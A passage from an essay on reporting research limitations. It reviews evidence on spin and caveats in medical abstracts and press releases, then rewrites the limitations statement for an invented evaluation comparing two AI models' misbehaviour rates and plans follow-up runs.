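The best evidence on how wording affects readers comes from medicine. In a randomised trial published in 2014, 300 clinicians each read one abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read the original abstract, which made the treatment seem more beneficial than the results showed (a practice called spin), and half read a version rewritten without spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). So the wording of a conclusion can influence even expert readers, though perhaps only slightly.

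Adding a caveat without changing the conclusion may have less effect. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without a short limitations section, typically 27 words long. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it. The difference of 0.19 points had an interval from −0.37 to 0.74, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

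This doesn't show that all caveats are useless. The paper's sample abstract describes the underlying studies as small, unblinded and of limited quality, with two closed early. It doesn't give the direction or size of the resulting error, and its conclusion is the same in both versions. That is much closer to the stock sentence about sample size than to a caveat with all five parts. The readers were also experienced researchers who had fairly low confidence to begin with and may have already discounted the results. Only 300 of the 4,807 people invited took part, so they may not be typical even of experts.

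These two trials give authors a reason not to rely on the limitations section alone, but they don't show that rewording a claim works better than adding a caveat. They used different abstracts and main questions, and their intervals overlap.

Claims can also lose their limits in press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The team summarised the results in a later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. A third or more of the releases gave stronger advice, or made stronger claims about causes or about humans, than the paper did. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release did, but exaggerated releases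 were no more likely to get coverage. This study of health research was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

Caveats may not put readers off. In three experiments, people who read news reports with a caveat such as "Further research is needed to validate the results" judged them more cautious than reports without one, and found them just as interesting and easy to follow. But readers can't tell from a caveat that vague how far to discount a number.

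None of these studies tested readers of AI evaluations. Those readers may respond differently, particularly if they mostly see a leaderboard.

### Does candour backfire?

Disclosure could make overclaiming worse. An author who has admitted a weakness late in the paper may feel free to write a bolder abstract, and can answer critics by pointing to the admission. Psychologists have raised a similar worry about advisers who disclose a conflict of interest and then feel entitled to give more biased advice. If readers also fail to discount the claim, as in the trial by Yavchitz and colleagues, the caveat protects the author without making the claim less persuasive.

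The worry is plausible, but the studies above covered readers, news stories and press releases, not how authors behave after writing a caveat. Okumura's paper has a frank limitations chapter and an abstract that omits some of its points, but the abstract might have been just as strongly worded without the chapter. Hiding the limitations wouldn't help, because readers would have the same bold claim and less information to question it. A better safeguard is to write the limitations before the abstract and require each one to change a number or a sentence in the abstract. That way, researchers delete a claim like "B misbehaves more than A" instead of using the limitations section to excuse it.

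Authors also fear that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. Over half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues raised this concern. One thought that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and another usually listed only three or four. Some admitted to playing down limits on how far their results generalise, because reviewers value general findings. Puhan and colleagues describe a similar fear in medicine.

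These are authors' beliefs about reviewers, which may not match what reviewers do. The participants were also willing to discuss limitations, and the researchers found them largely through social media and their own networks. Ross and Bibler Zaidi cite contrary evidence from medical education journals, where one of the top reasons reviewers gave for recommending acceptance was that the interpretation took account of the study's limitations.

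Both could be true if reviewers dislike long lists of weaknesses but appreciate conclusions that allow for them. A number helps here too, because a reviewer who reads only that "some models refused" may imagine the worst. Flathers and colleagues could show that excluding refusals raised one model's score by only 0.011. Some authors will still lose a publication by being candid. A reviewer might well reject the invented evaluation after learning that its comparison doesn't hold, and would be right to do so if that comparison was all the paper had to offer.

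### The finished statement

The draft's headline was "B misbehaves more than A (40% against 30%)". The researchers could replace it with this:

> In five scenarios, the judge found the behaviour in 6 of 20 responses from model A and 8 of 20 from model B. We accessed A through its maker's interface and got 8 refusals, and accessed B through a reseller and got none. These results do not show which model misbehaves more.

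If nobody has checked the judge's verdicts by hand, the full limitations statement could read as follows. The sentence numbers are only for reference in the table below.

> (1) We do not rank the models because we reached A through its maker's interface and B through a reseller, and this difference could explain the 10-point gap or hide a gap in the other direction. (2) Running both models on the same hosts would separate the effect of the model from that of the service. (3) We requested a temperature of 0 for B and left A at its defaults, but B's responses varied, which suggests that the setting had no effect, so we do not treat its 40% as a temperature-0 rate. (4) A refused 8 of 20 requests, all in scenarios 4 and 5, and we counted these as not showing the behaviour. (5) Excluding the refusals raises A's rate to 50% (6 of 12), which equals B's rate on the other three scenarios, and if A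 had answered every request, its rate could have been anything from 30% to 70%. (6) We wrote the five scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. (7) All six of A's responses that showed the behaviour came from two scenarios, and dropping any one scenario would change its rate to between 12.5% and 37.5%, so the rates describe only these five scenarios. (8) With 20 responses per model, the 95% interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −18 to +36 points if responses are independent, and it would be wider for new scenarios. (9) Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts by hand, and each wrong verdict changes a model's rate by 5 points.

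| Sentence | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Withdraws the comparison between the models |
| 2 | Names the test that could restore it |
| 3 | Narrows B's 40% to whatever settings the reseller actually used |
| 4 | Fixes the meaning of A's 30% as a share of all requests |
| 5 | Replaces 30% with a range for any claim about what A would do if it always answered |
| 6 | Gives the likely direction of the error for anyone who applies the rates to ordinary use |
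| 7 | Narrows both rates to the five scenarios |
| 8 | Widens the interval, and shows that chance alone could also have produced the gap |
| 9 | Gives the cost of each judging error, since the number of errors is unknown |

The improved version of the stock sentence included the number of responses per model (356). The statement leaves it out because more responses wouldn't remove the provider confound.

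Unless the judge was badly wrong, the results still support two limited findings: both models can show the behaviour as served, and A does so reliably in scenario 1. A developer could start investigating either finding immediately.

### What to run next

The most valuable next step is to read all 40 responses, which would take perhaps an hour or two and require no new runs. This would show where the judge made mistakes, whether B's repeated responses were identical, and whether A's refusals were objections to the behaviour or to the test.

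Next, the researchers should run both models on one host that offers both, at default settings and with the same five scenarios. This takes only 40 responses and removes the provider confound for that host. Another 40 responses on a second shared host would show whether the result depends on the host. The researchers would then need to find out what the reseller did with the temperature setting only if they still want to publish B's original rate.

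After that, adding scenarios would help more than collecting more responses to the original five. If the researchers write 15 more and collect two responses per scenario from each model, they need 80 responses in all. Assuming, as before, a 0.5 correlation between responses to the same scenario, each model's effective sample size would rise from 8 to about 27. More responses to the original five scenarios could never raise it above 10, so collecting them should come last. Teams with enough time could skip the 40-response run and send all 20 scenarios to the shared host from the start.

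Even 20 scenarios would reliably detect only a large difference. If A's true rate were 30%, B's would have to be about 67% for the study to have 80% power. Detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 40% would take about 534 responses per model. At two responses per scenario, the researchers would have to write 267 scenarios, or somewhat fewer if the same scenarios tend to provoke both models. Before writing them, they should ask whether anyone would choose a different model because of a 10-point gap.
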